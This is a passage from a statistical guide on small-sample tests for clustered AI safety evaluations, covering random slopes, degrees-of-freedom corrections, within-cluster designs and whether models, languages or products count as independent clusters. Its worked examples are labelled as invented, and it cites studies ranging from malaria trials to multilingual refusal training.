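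The two models can therefore have the same mean and variance, but they predict different distributions of counts. With a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 2, the negative binomial model predicts that 79% of runs have no violations, and the observation-level model predicts 73%. A Poisson model with the same mean predicts 61%. The analyst can compare these figures with the share of runs in the data that have no violations.

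The observation-level model is harder to fit when violations are rare. It has one random effect per run, and the only information about each effect is a single count, usually zero. The Laplace approximation tends to be inaccurate here, so the negative binomial model is the safer default for sparse counts.

### Simulations with few clusters

In *Use of between-within degrees of freedom*, Staggs and Feldman (2021) simulated whole-cluster trials with negative binomial outcomes. The trials had 5, 10, 15 or 20 clusters, with an average of 3, 6 or 12 observations per cluster and an ICC of 0.1 or 0.4. For each of the 24 combinations, they generated 1,000 datasets and fitted a negative binomial GLMM to each by restricted pseudo-likelihood.

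For the treatment effect, coverage of the 95% intervals ranged from 93.1% to 96.7% with between-within DDF and from 93.2% to 96.8% with Kenward-Roger. This corresponds to type I error rates of about 3% to 7%, and much of that spread is simulation noise. The two methods gave nearly identical intervals in most settings, including those with five clusters.

The intervals were accurate but wide. With five clusters, the upper limit for the rate ratio was typically about 5.5 times the lower limit at an ICC of 0.1 and about 30 times at an ICC of 0.4. With 20 clusters, these factors fell to 1.8 and 3.2.

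The widths hardly changed as clusters grew from 3 to 12 observations, and they match those from a t-test on exactly known cluster rates. Under the published settings, clusters of three should have been noisier, so the simulated counts may have been larger or less variable than described. The study is therefore better evidence about having few clusters than about having few events.

Staggs and Feldman also simulated patients who provided 3, 6 or 9 counts over time, with each patient as a cluster. The counts were autocorrelated, so those close together in time were more alike than those far apart, as weekly user reports for one product might be. When the model included this correlation and each patient had three counts, the Kenward-Roger intervals were erratic. With 15 patients, one version of the method gave intervals for the time trend with an average width of 5.45, compared with 0.67 for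 between-within DDF, although their coverage was almost the same (96.9% and 96.2%).

Between-within intervals were more accurate overall, but their coverage fell to about 91% in a few settings with five patients. Modelling the autocorrelation helped little compared with using a plain random intercept, and it made fitting less reliable. With 20 patients and nine counts each, about 86% of the autocorrelated models produced usable intervals, compared with 98% of the simpler ones. A company that is comparing average rates between whole clusters can avoid the autocorrelation problem by adding up each product's weekly reports.

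Most other simulations of count outcomes use at least ten clusters. Staggs and Feldman describe a 2019 study by McNeish in which Kenward-Roger performed very well in Poisson mixed models with as few as ten clusters, each with at least 12 observations. McNeish compared maximum likelihood by adaptive quadrature with penalized quasi-likelihood, which is a cruder approximation but can use the restricted likelihood. In small samples, the bias of maximum likelihood was a bigger problem than the error from the cruder approximation. This finding and the Poisson simulations by Qiu and colleagues agree with the results for binary outcomes.

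Some uncorrected tests do not reject too often. Staggs and Feldman cite simulations by Bell and Grunwald of repeated counts in ten or more clusters, where uncorrected maximum-likelihood tests and Kenward-Roger tests both had error rates of 2% to 5% if the model had the right correlation structure. *Methods for dealing with unequal cluster sizes in cluster randomized trials* summarizes a comparison of five methods for counts, in which unequal sizes lowered the power of the cluster-level t-test, made its intervals too wide, and affected the coverage of GEE with 10 or 20 clusters.

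### Malaria episodes in eight villages

A malaria trial shows how much the choice of analysis can matter for counts. In *Efficacy and risk of harms of repeat ivermectin mass drug administrations*, Foy, Alout and colleagues (2019) tested whether repeated doses of ivermectin, a drug that kills mosquitoes feeding on treated people, would reduce malaria in young children. They assigned four villages to repeated doses and four to a single dose. The 327 children in the repeated-dose villages had 648 malaria episodes and the 263 in the single-dose villages had 647, a rate ratio of about 0.81. The published p-value was 0.0009.

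In *The Lancet*, Bradley, Moulton and Hayes (2019) objected that GEE and random-effects models were inappropriate with only eight clusters, the villages. Their cluster-level tests gave p-values of 0.34 to 0.38. When Foy and colleagues checked their own analysis, they found that they had used the 233 households as clusters instead of the villages. Correcting this raised their p-value to 0.0083. Foy and colleagues argued that the cluster-level tests were overly conservative because combining the counts discards information about individual children and households.

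That information can't make up for having so few villages. When planning the 14-village trial, Foy and colleagues assumed, based on the first trial, that rates vary between villages with a standard deviation equal to 22% of the mean. With four villages per arm, that variation plus Poisson noise gives a standard error of about 0.17 for the log rate ratio. The p-value with 6 degrees of freedom is then about 0.24, much closer to the cluster-level results than to 0.0083.

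In *Design and analysis of a 2-year parallel follow-up*, Jackson, Colborn and colleagues (2021) simulated trials similar to the larger trial, with count outcomes, to choose an analysis for it. According to Staggs and Feldman, the simulations used 6 to 18 clusters of 37 to 127 people. Uncorrected Poisson mixed models tended to reject the null hypothesis too often. Kenward-Roger tests did not, but they were extremely conservative under one study design, with error rates of 0.92% and 1.86%.

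Jackson and colleagues found that unweighted cluster summaries and mixed models with a small-sample correction both had high power and controlled the error rate. GEE with a correction also controlled the error rate but had no more power than the corrected mixed model. Jackson and colleagues recommended pseudo-likelihood with the Kenward-Roger correction for the new trial, and Foy and colleagues adopted a Poisson mixed model with that correction.

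The larger trial found almost no difference. ContagionLive's *Ivermectin Does Not Reach Primary Endpoint in Burkina Faso Malaria Trial* (2025) reports 1.78 malaria cases per 100 person-weeks with ivermectin and 1.84 without (p = 0.87). The second trial used a different dose, and many children also received preventive malaria drugs, so its result doesn't prove that the first was a false positive. But the first trial's p-value of 0.0009 greatly overstated the evidence from eight villages.

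### When most products have no incidents

None of these simulations covers a company that counts serious incidents in six products with millions of conversations each. Jackson and colleagues came closest in the number and size of clusters, but malaria was common in the trial they modelled, at about two episodes per child. Evidence on fewer than ten large clusters with rare events is almost entirely indirect. When events are rare, a count contains nearly the same information as a yes-or-no outcome. The very conservative tests and failed fits that Thompson and colleagues found with about one expected event per cluster therefore probably occur with counts too.

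Suppose each product has 2 million conversations. The three products without the filter have 5, 1 and 3 incidents, and the three with it have 0, 1 and 0. The totals are 9 and 1, so the estimated rate ratio is 0.11. Common tests disagree widely about these ten incidents:

| Analysis | p-value |
|---|---|
| Poisson GLMM, LRT with chi-squared cut-off | 0.007 |
| Exact test on the two totals | 0.02 |
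| Poisson GLMM, Wald test with normal cut-off | 0.04 |
| Poisson GLMM, LRT with F cut-off, 4 DDF | 0.05 |
| t-test on the six rates | 0.09 |
| Poisson GLMM, Wald test with 4 DDF | 0.11 |
| Permutation test | 0.20 |

Maximum likelihood estimates τ² as zero here, because the counts within each group vary no more than Poisson counts would. All the GLMM results therefore assume, as the exact test does, that the products have the same underlying rate apart from the filter's effect. The data are too sparse to check this assumption. With an average of 3 incidents per product, a τ² of 0.17 would raise the variance of the counts only from 3 to 4.7, and three products are too few to tell those values apart.

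If the one incident with the filter had not happened, the estimated rate ratio would be zero and its log would be minus infinity. The software would stop at a large negative number with a very large standard error, and the Wald test would give a p-value near 1 despite totals of 9 and 0. The LRT statistic would still be finite (12.5), but it would rely on the same zero estimate of τ². Adding half an incident to every product avoids the infinite log but causes the same kind of bias as it does for log odds. Staggs and Feldman consider adding a constant to counts an unsatisfying workaround.

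More exposure helps here, unlike in the earlier examples with hundreds of harmful responses. The sampling variance of a log rate, like that of a log odds, shrinks as incidents accumulate. If the between-product variance τ² is 0.17, the sampling variance is larger until each product has about six expected incidents.

A company that can't wait that long can still report how often incidents occurred. In the original example, the rates were 1.5 per million conversations without the filter (95% interval 0.7 to 2.8) and 0.17 with it (0.004 to 0.93). These intervals assume that incidents are independent, and they apply only to the tested products. They don't show that the filter caused the difference, because the comparison is between different products.

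With no incidents in the 6 million filtered conversations, the company can report an upper limit. If every product has the same rate, the 95% upper limit is 0.5 per million, because a higher rate would produce no incidents less than 5% of the time. For a claim about products in general, the limit depends on how much rates vary between products. The table assumes that they follow a gamma distribution:

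| Standard deviation of product rates ÷ mean | 95% upper limit for the average rate, per million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.43 (τ² of about 0.17) | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 6.7 |

In the last row, most products are very safe and a few are dangerous, so three clean products are weak evidence about the average. The company can't tell from the three zeros which row is correct, so it should give the limit under several assumptions and list each product's incidents and exposure. Bradley and colleagues recommend publishing each cluster's results for any trial with fewer than 30 clusters.

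## Testing every cluster with and without the mitigation

Running every product or language both with and without a filter removes chance differences between the filtered and unfiltered groups. A company still needs a small-sample test if it wants to generalize to products or languages it hasn't tested, because a filter may work better in some than in others.

### What cancels and what remains

The mixed model for this design adds a random slope, which is each cluster's own deviation in the size of the effect:

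log[pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)] = β₀ + uᵢ + (β₁ + sᵢ)xᵢⱼ,  with sᵢ ~ Normal(0, ω²)

Let Dᵢ be cluster i's log odds of harm with the filter minus its log odds without. The baseline terms β₀ and uᵢ appear in both and cancel, so Dᵢ is β₁ + sᵢ plus sampling noise. With n separate prompts in each condition, its variance is about ω² + 2v/n, where v = 1/[p(1 − p)] and p is the rate of harmful responses. The average over K clusters has this variance:

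(ω² + 2v/n) / K

The baseline variance τ² has dropped out, so it doesn't matter if the model is far more prone to harm in one language than in another. More prompts reduce the noise term, 2v/n, but not ω².

With very many prompts, the data amount to K values of Dᵢ, so the right test is a one-sample t-test. It has K − 1 degrees of freedom, compared with K − 2 for a whole-cluster test. The cut-off is 2.776 with five clusters, 2.365 with eight and 2.201 with 12.

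Several of the usual rules for the DDF give a very different number. With five languages and 400 prompts per condition in each, there are 4,000 observations. The between-within rule has the best record in whole-cluster tests, but it is wrong here because it treats the filter as a within-cluster variable and assigns it 3,994 DDF, which makes the t distribution almost identical to the normal. Containment also gives 3,994 if the model has only a random intercept, but it gives 4 if the model includes a random slope. Satterthwaite's method gives about 4, but only if the model includes that slope.

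Including the slope doesn't make an uncorrected test safe. For five large clusters of equal size, the formulas for the whole-cluster case carry over with K − 1 in place of K − 2 and give these type I error rates:

| Test in a model with a random slope | Large-sample cut-off | Cut-off with 4 DDF |
|---|---|---|
| Wald, restricted likelihood | 12.2% | 5.0% |
| Wald, maximum likelihood | 15.4% | 6.8% |
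| LRT | 9.8% | 1.9% |

For continuous outcomes, simulations support combining a random slope with a small-sample correction. *Evaluating two small-sample corrections for fixed-effects standard errors and inferences* found that random-slope models with the Kenward-Roger correction kept error rates close to 5% for within-cluster effects, even when the variance between clusters was uneven. Under the same conditions, error rates for between-cluster effects ranged from 0 to 15%.

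### An example with five languages

Suppose a company tests a filter in five languages, with 400 prompts in each language before switching it on and a separate 400 afterwards. The figures are invented:

| Language | Harmful before | Harmful after | Odds ratio | Log odds ratio | Standard error from the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 20 | 0.47 | −0.747 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 60 | 45 | 0.72 | −0.331 | 0.21 |
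| 3 | 80 | 70 | 0.85 | −0.164 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 50 | 48 | 0.95 | −0.047 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 70 | 40 | 0.52 | −0.647 | 0.21 |

Harmful responses fell from 300 to 223 out of 2,000, or from 15% to 11%. The filter appears to have nearly halved the odds of harm in languages 1 and 5 but hardly changed them in language 4.

The five log odds ratios average −0.387, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.68. Their standard deviation is 0.302, so the standard error of the average is 0.302/√5, or 0.135, and t is −2.86. With 4 degrees of freedom, p is 0.046, and the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.47 to 0.99. Other analyses of the same data give very different p-values:

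| Analysis | p-value |
|---|---|
| z-test on the pooled totals | 0.0003 |
| Common effect in all languages, weighted by precision | 0.0004 |
| Random slope, restricted Wald test, normal cut-off | 0.004 |
| Random slope, LRT, chi-squared cut-off | 0.02 |
| t-test on the five log odds ratios, 4 DDF | 0.046 |
| Sign-flip test | 0.0625 |
| Random slope, LRT, F cut-off with 4 DDF | 0.08 |

The rows for random-slope models are approximate because they assume the five log odds ratios are equally precise. Under the same assumption, the Bartlett correction that Hanada and Sugimoto use for averages over a few studies gives a p-value of 0.046, the same as the t-test. The sign-flip p-value is the lowest that test can give with five clusters.

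The first two analyses ignore differences in the filter's effect between languages. The second gives each language its own baseline but assumes that the filter multiplies the odds of harm by the same factor in all of them. A GLMM with only a random intercept makes the same assumption and would give almost the same p-value. These small p-values are good evidence that the filter reduced harm in the five tested languages, where prompt noise is the only relevant uncertainty, but the evidence for languages in general is borderline.

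An analyst might first test whether the effect varies across clusters. The standard heterogeneity test adds up the squared deviations of the log odds ratios from their weighted average, each divided by its sampling variance. The total here is 6.94, which gives p = 0.14 on a chi-squared distribution with 4 degrees of freedom. Subtracting the average sampling variance (0.050) from the observed variance of the log odds ratios (0.091) leaves an estimate of about 0.04 for ω². If this estimate is right, nearly half of the observed variance is real. The test would detect variation of this size only about 27% of the time, so its result doesn't justify dropping the random slope.

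If ω² is 0.04, an analysis that assumes a common effect has an error rate of about 15%. Dropping the slope only when the heterogeneity test is non-significant lowers this to about 11%, still more than twice the nominal rate. In most studies the test misses the variation, so the standard error is too small.

The variation also makes the effect in a sixth language hard to predict precisely. If effects are normally distributed across languages, a test of a new language with 400 prompts per condition should give an odds ratio between 0.27 and 1.70. More prompts in the first five languages would narrow this range only slightly. *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models* (2026) likewise describes slope variation in an unseen cluster as irreducible when predicting for new medical centres. Modelling that variation still improved estimates of the common effects. With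 ten clusters, adding a random intercept reduced prediction error by 9.4% compared with an ordinary linear model, and adding a random slope as well reduced it by 11.8%.

### Leaving out the random slope

A random-intercept model uses 2v/n where it should use ω² + 2v/n. As the number of prompts grows, its standard error shrinks towards zero while the true standard error levels off, so the false-positive rate rises. The figures below assume a 10% rate of harmful responses and ω = 0.2, which is close to the estimate for the five languages. With ω = 0.2 and an average odds ratio of 0.70, the central 95% of languages would have odds ratios between 0.47 and 1.04.

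| Prompts per condition in each cluster | Type I error rate without the random slope |
|---|---|
| 100 | 7% |
| 400 | 14% |
| 2,000 | 36% |
| 10,000 | 65% |

These rates don't depend on the number of clusters, because the model understates the standard error by the same proportion with 50 languages as with five.

*Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect while optimizing power* (Aarts, Dolan and colleagues, 2015) confirms this with simulations of neuroscience experiments. The simulations had 50 clusters, each with 5 to 105 observations per condition, and no average effect. When the effect varied most between clusters, a model with only a random intercept gave false positives up to about 50% of the time. The false positive rate still reached about 20% when the standard deviation of the effect was 0.16 of the spread within clusters. A paired t-test on the cluster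 means and a multilevel model with a random slope both gave correct error rates.

Aarts and colleagues also found that using a random intercept on its own can be worse than ignoring the clusters. When baselines differed widely, an ordinary t-test on all the observations had an error rate of up to about 35%, compared with 50% for the random-intercept model. Baseline differences add noise to the ordinary test, which inflates its standard error and offsets part of the omitted variation. The random intercept removes that noise, so the model's standard error is not inflated in this way.

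Other papers give similar warnings. *Post-Selection Inference for Multiverse Analysis in Mixed-Effects Models (PIMAX)* (2026) lists omitting relevant random slopes among the causes of inflated error rates. *Sign-Flipping Score Tests for Fixed Effects in Multivariate Clustered Data* (2026) simulated data in which the effects of the treatment and a covariate varied across clusters. The mixed model's performance depended heavily on having the right random effects. A test that flips the signs of whole clusters' contributions controlled the error rate and had about as much power as the correctly specified mixed model. *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology* recommends random slopes as standard practice in GLMMs.

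For binary and count outcomes with few clusters, the most direct evidence comes from *Increased risk of type I errors for detecting heterogeneity of treatment effects*, the January 2026 study of subgroup comparisons. In its simulations with 12 clusters of 100 people, continuous and count outcomes had even higher error rates than binary ones when the model left out the slope:

| Outcome | Random intercept only | Random intercept and slope | Singular fits per 1,000 with the slope |
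|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 20.5% | 4.0% | 159 |
| Binary | 13.8% | 6.0% | 236 |
| Count | 35.6% | 4.1% | 17 |

All these tests already used a small-sample correction. Count outcomes probably did worst without the slope because each count carries more information than a yes-or-no outcome, so less sampling noise hid the omitted variation. The simulated variation was also somewhat larger for counts. Adding clusters didn't solve the problem. For counts, the model without the slope had an error rate of 47.2% with 50 clusters and 46.5% with 100.

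This evidence applies to a filter test only by analogy. The study assigned the treatment to whole clusters and tested whether its effect differed between subgroups, by comparing the subgroup differences within each cluster between the two arms. A within-cluster filter test instead measures the difference between filter on and filter off in each cluster, then averages those differences across clusters. The omitted variation has the same effect in both cases, but the exact error rates may differ.

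The study also reanalysed the PROUD trial of opioid-addiction care to test whether the programme's effect on days of acute care differed between men and women. The model with only a random intercept gave an interaction of −0.14 with a standard error of 0.04 (p = 0.01). Adding a random slope for sex changed the estimate to 0.21 and raised the standard error to 0.45 (p = 0.64). An analyst using the simpler model would have reported a sex difference that data from the 12 clinics can't establish.

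### When the estimated slope variance is zero

With few clusters, the software often estimates ω² as zero even when the effect varies across clusters. If the true values match the estimates from the five languages, this would happen in about 30% of studies with restricted likelihood and 40% with maximum likelihood. The fitted model is then the same as one without the random slope, so its standard error is too small by the same amount.

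In *Fixed or random?*, Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler (2022) simulated the heights of plants on two to eight mountains, with an average of 200 plants per mountain. Temperature had no average effect on height, but its effect varied from mountain to mountain. They fitted the correct linear mixed model to 5,000 datasets for each number of mountains. The false-positive rate for the average effect was about 10% among datasets with singular fits. Among the rest, it rose from 1% with two mountains to 3% with eight.

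Whether a fit is singular depends on the data, so neither figure is the error rate of the whole procedure. But the 10% rate applies to an analyst who sees the warning. Oberpriller and colleagues advise first dropping the correlation between intercepts and slopes. If the fit is still singular, they advise switching to a regression that estimates each cluster's effect separately and then bootstraps the average. This regression was conservative in their simulations.

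Statisticians disagree about how complex the model should be. According to Oberpriller and colleagues, Barr and colleagues recommend starting with every random effect the design allows and simplifying only if the fit fails, while Matuschek and colleagues prefer simpler models and accept a somewhat higher error rate to gain more power. Oberpriller and colleagues reject that tradeoff, partly because some researchers try several analyses and report only the significant ones. But when the true structure is in doubt, they suggest starting with a random intercept and testing for slopes. This advice is risky with five clusters, for the same reason that the heterogeneity test was a poor guide to dropping the slope.

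The subgroup study offers some support for the opposing view. It recommends refitting without the slope when a fit is singular and the random effects are small. In simulations with 50 clusters and a tenth of the original variation, this procedure had error rates of 5.3% to 6.7%. But with only 12 clusters and the original variation, it brought back much of the excess error for binary outcomes. An evaluator with few clusters can't tell which situation applies, since singular fits are common in both.

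A simpler safeguard is to keep the cut-off based on K − 1 even when the estimate of ω² is zero. In the five-language example, a normal cut-off after a zero estimate would give an error rate of about 15%, while the cut-off of 2.776 would give about 4%. Analysts have to set the DDF by hand to keep the K − 1 cut-off, because Satterthwaite's method ignores a variance that the software has estimated as zero. A t-test on the cluster log odds ratios also avoids the problem if each cluster has enough harmful responses in both conditions.

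Analysts who drop the correlation between intercepts and slopes should also check how they coded the filter. If off is 0 and on is 1, the model's variance between products cannot be lower with the filter on than with it off. Coding the conditions as −½ and +½ avoids this restriction.

### Running the two conditions at different times

The five-language test was also weak because the company ran all the prompts without the filter before running any with it. If an update to the Korean version of a product went live between the two runs, the filter's measured effect in Korean would include the effect of the update. In a within-cluster test, changes that affect only some clusters act like variation in the filter's effect, and adding prompts can't average them out.

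Medical researchers face this problem in cluster crossover trials, in which hospitals switch between treatments from one period to the next. *Cluster randomized crossover trials with very few clusters but multiple periods* simulated such trials with two, four and six clusters, generating 5,000 datasets per setting. Half the clusters started with the treatment and half without it, and outcomes were continuous. In one setting, four clusters each had two periods and the ICC was 0.05, but only half of the variance between clusters persisted from one period to the next. The error rates were:

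| Analysis | Type I error rate |
|---|---|
| Random intercept only | 19.1% |
| Random intercept and a random effect for each cluster in each period | 11.1% |
| t-test on cluster-period averages, K − 2 DDF | 4.8% |

The second model includes the right sources of variation but still uses a cut-off from the normal distribution, which is too lenient with four clusters. The t-test has K − 2 degrees of freedom here, one fewer than before, because it also estimates the change over time that all the clusters share. When baselines were perfectly stable between periods, even the random-intercept model had an error rate close to 5% with six clusters.

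The model with cluster-period effects was often hard to fit. With two clusters and two periods, it failed to produce an estimate in up to 40% of datasets, and many of the successful fits were singular. The t-test avoided these problems but had less power because of its stricter cut-off. With two clusters and two periods, the t-test couldn't be used because no degrees of freedom remained.

Switching the mitigation on and off more often helps average out temporary changes. With four clusters and six periods, the second model's error rate fell to 7.2%, while the random-intercept model's stayed at 20.0%. The t-test now had 14 degrees of freedom and an error rate of 5.4%, but those degrees of freedom are valid only because the simulated treatment worked equally well in every cluster. If a filter's effect varies, the analyst should first calculate a single difference between the on and off periods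 for each language, however many times the company switched the filter.

Evaluators can usually solve this more easily than hospitals can, by freezing the product versions and running both conditions at the same time, in random order. They can also use the same prompts in both conditions, which reduces the noise term below 2v/n.

### Precision and power

A whole-cluster test with n prompts in each of K clusters, half of them filtered, gives the average effect on the log odds a variance of about:

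4(τ² + v/n) / K

A within-cluster test with n prompts per condition has a variance of (ω² + 2v/n)/K, but it uses twice as many prompts as a between-cluster test with n prompts per cluster. If the within-cluster test also uses n prompts per cluster, split evenly between the conditions, its variance becomes (ω² + 4v/n)/K. Both designs then have the same noise term, and their variances differ only in the other term of the numerator, which is ω² for the within-cluster test and 4τ² for the between-cluster test.

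The whole-cluster formula understates the variance because it leaves out variation in the filter's effect among the filtered clusters. Including this variation adds 2ω² to the numerator if effects are unrelated to baselines. Even if they are related, the whole-cluster variance minus the within-cluster variance is Var(2uᵢ + sᵢ)/K, which can't be negative. The within-cluster design is therefore at least as precise for the same number of prompts.

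The next table compares standard errors for eight clusters, a 10% rate of harmful responses, τ² = 0.17 and ω² = 0.04:

| Total prompts per cluster | Whole-cluster standard error | Within-cluster standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 4,000 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| 20,000 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Unlimited | 0.29 | 0.07 |

In the whole-cluster design, sampling noise equals the variance between clusters at about 65 prompts per cluster, and adding more prompts soon stops helping. The within-cluster design reaches the corresponding point at about 560 prompts per condition, or 1,100 per cluster, because the variance that extra prompts can't reduce is smaller. If the effect varied half as much (ω = 0.1), that point would come at about 2,200 prompts per condition.

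Beyond that point, money is better spent on more clusters than on more prompts. In the five-language example, the 95% interval for the log odds ratio extends 0.38 on either side of the estimate. With unlimited prompts in the same five languages, it would typically extend about 0.25. With ten languages and 400 prompts per condition in each, it would extend about 0.22, because the average covers more languages and the cut-off falls to 2.262.

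Power depends on the same quantities. Suppose the filter multiplies the odds of harm by 0.70 on average, and p, τ² and ω² keep their earlier values. The company uses a t-test with K − 1 degrees of freedom for the within-cluster design and K − 2 for the whole-cluster design. With five clusters, the whole-cluster test compares three clusters with the other two.

| Clusters | Within-cluster, 400 prompts per condition | Within-cluster, unlimited prompts | Whole-cluster, 800 prompts per cluster |
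|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 84% | 10% |
| 8 | 80% | 99% | 17% |
| 12 | 95% | over 99% | 26% |

Unlimited prompts would add no more than two percentage points to the last column. With five languages and 400 prompts per condition, the within-cluster test has a 50% chance of detecting this effect, but eight languages are enough to reach the conventional target of 80%. These figures depend heavily on ω, which the company has to guess before the test. An estimate from a pilot in three or four languages would be too imprecise to rely on, so the company should repeat the calculation for several plausible values of ω.

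Aarts and colleagues found the same limit in their simulations, where power kept rising as they added clusters but sometimes levelled off well below 100% as they added observations. They also suggest adding a cluster-level covariate to explain some of the variation. For a filter, this might be the amount of training data in each language. If the filter works better in languages with more data, including the covariate reduces the unexplained part of ω² and shows where the filter needs improvement. With only five languages, the covariate would have to explain a good part of the variation to be worth the degree of freedom it uses.

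A whole-cluster test is still necessary if the company can no longer run the old configuration, or if one condition may influence the other. For example, users who have encountered the filter may learn to phrase requests differently, and an agent with persistent memory may carry information from one run into the next. When neither problem applies, the company should test every cluster with and without the mitigation.

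## Whether models, languages and prompt families are the right clusters

Every small-sample correction starts from a count of clusters, so an evaluator first has to decide which grouping of the prompts to count. Three questions help with any candidate, whether it is a product, a model, a language or a prompt family (a set of prompts made from one template, scenario or attack type):

1. Did the evaluator draw the clusters from a wider set, or do they stand for one?
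2. Did the evaluator assign the mitigation to whole clusters?
3. Are the clusters independent of one another?

By Abadie and colleagues' rule, an analysis should correct for clustering only if the data were sampled by cluster or the mitigation was assigned to whole clusters. The correction works only if the clusters are independent, because all the small-sample tests assume independence.

### Products that run on one model

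The six products in the running example all use the same language model and the same filter. If the filter happens to suit that model, it will work unusually well in all six products at once. The filter's effect in product i is then

β₁ + c + sᵢ

where β₁ is the average effect across all base models the company might use, c is a deviation shared by every product on this base model, and sᵢ is the product's own deviation. Let c have variance ω_c² and sᵢ have variance ω². With very many prompts per product, the average effect over K products has this variance:

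ω_c² + ω²/K

The spread among the products reveals only ω², because c moves all six effects by the same amount. A t-test therefore uses ω²/K and leaves out ω_c². Let ρ be the shared fraction of the variance, ω_c² / (ω_c² + ω²). Six products then carry as much information as 6 / (1 + 5ρ) independent ones:

| Shared fraction of the variance (ρ) | Equivalent number of independent products | Type I error rate, t-test with 5 DDF |
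|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 5.0% |
| 0.1 | 4 | 10.3% |
| 0.2 | 3 | 16.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 37.6% |

No rule for the degrees of freedom fixes this. The between-within rule uses the number of products, while Satterthwaite and Kenward-Roger use the variation that the model can estimate, and c affects neither. An analyst could guess ρ and choose a stricter cut-off, but could not check the guess against the data.

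This is not a problem if next year's products will run on the same model, because c is then part of the effect the company wants to know. If the company plans to change the model, it has tested the filter on only one base model, however many products it used. A better test would put two or three products on each of several base models, average the effects within each base model, and treat the base models as the clusters.

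In a whole-cluster test, a shared baseline cancels out only if both arms use the same base model. If products A, B and C form one arm and run on an older model, while D, E and F form the other and run on a newer one, no analysis of those six products can separate the filter's effect from the difference between the models.

### Models with common ancestors

Evaluators often count versions, fine-tunes and even sampling settings as separate models. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models from five developers on 315 harmful requests in ten languages. Each model was run at up to four sampling settings, giving 61 configurations. Earlier work had found models least safe in languages with little training data, but 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English. Those 22 include every Grok and DeepSeek configuration and two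 from Claude. The result is therefore stronger evidence about two developers' models than about the share of all models that are least safe in English, and Zhang and colleagues describe the pattern as specific to model families.

Models from different developers may not be independent either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that forecast errors by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Evidence is mixed on whether common ancestry strengthens the correlation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantially higher correlations between models with the same developer or base architecture. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had about 15 small models estimate unfamiliar quantities and found no clear difference between same-family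 pairs and others. In the same study, errors from two runs of the same model correlated at 0.906, so 30 runs gave about as much information as 1.1 independent ones.

These figures can't serve as ρ in the table above. They describe errors on individual questions, including some that every model gets wrong. In a within-cluster test, much of that shared difficulty cancels because each model gets the same prompts with and without the mitigation. The similarity that matters is in the mitigation's effects across models, which none of these papers measured. The figures are a reason to doubt independence, but they don't show how large the dependence is.

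In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) advises researchers with fewer than about five independent models to treat their results as essentially descriptive, label any test as highly tentative, and avoid generalizing beyond the models they tested. Lin suggests basing general claims on prompts instead, since a researcher can sample many of them from a defined population.

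This is good advice, although a test can still be valid with fewer than five clusters. With four independent models, a within-cluster design and normally distributed effects, a t-test with 3 degrees of freedom has a false-positive rate of exactly 5%. But four models are too few to check those assumptions, and the cut-off of 3.182 means that the test will miss many real effects. Independence is the harder condition to meet. An evaluator who tests two versions of one model and three fine-tunes of another may have only two independent models rather than five.

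*GYROval*, the benchmark of cultural values, says in its review of methods that ranking models requires treating them as clusters, and that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests with a nominal error rate of 5% have actual error rates of 8% to 12%. But its own analysis treats the 20 models as a fixed panel and its 225 short scenarios as the sample.

The quoted error rates are about right for an uncorrected test. The calculation for large, equal clusters gives an error rate of 11.8% with ten clusters and 7.9% with 20 for an uncorrected GEE or maximum-likelihood Wald test. Economists' simulations of similar tests gave 11.8% and 8.1% in one case and 8.0% and 5.8% in another. A t-test on one number per model would bring the rate back to about 5%, so the excess is avoidable even with a small panel.

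Those rates apply to comparisons between groups of models, such as the panel's eight Russian-developed models against the other 12, but not to a ranking of 20 named models. In a ranking, each model is of interest in itself and the uncertainty comes from the scenarios, so *GYROval* is right to analyse scenarios. A comparison between groups would also have fewer than 20 independent models, because Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT gave identical answers on all 214 scenarios for which both had valid responses.

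### Languages differ in how well a mitigation works

Evaluators usually choose languages for practical reasons. Vij and colleagues wanted some languages with more training data and some with less, and could draw on native speakers at the participating institutes. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its language model, measures safety in nine "priority languages". If those nine are all the company cares about, they are fixed clusters. The ten languages in the government exercise are harder to classify, because readers will want to draw conclusions about other languages from them even though they don't statistically represent the world's languages.

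The conclusion can change a lot from one language to another. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, started with two Llama models that other developers had altered to stop them refusing. They retrained the models to refuse, using only English examples, and tested them with 1,400 harmful prompts in each of 12 European languages. The table shows the share of prompts that drew a harmful response in six of them:

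| Language | 8B model, before | 8B model, after | 70B model, before | 70B model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 74.7% | 0.9% | 81.1% | 0.05% |
| Spanish | 73.5% | 0.4% | 76.2% | 0.2% |
| German | 26.2% | 1.7% | 49.8% | 1.4% |
| Slovak | 62.1% | 3.6% | 72.1% | 13.5% |
| Slovenian | 58.2% | 2.1% | 73.3% | 19.8% |
| Latvian | 53.9% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 7.5% |

English-only training almost eliminated harmful responses in English, but the larger model still responded harmfully to a fifth of the Slovenian prompts. Training that model on all 12 languages cut the Slovenian rate to 1.5%. For the smaller model, the effect of English-only training across the 12 languages averages −4.3 on the log-odds scale, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 after subtracting the noise from the prompts. That standard deviation is far larger than the 0.2 assumed for the filter in the five-language example,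 although the filter's average effect was also much smaller.

Each "after" column comes from a single training run. All 16,800 responses in the 12 languages share whatever was peculiar to that run, so each base model provides only one observation for a claim about English-only training as a method. The larger model did much worse than the smaller one in Slovak and Slovenian, but telling whether size or chance was responsible would require repeated runs.

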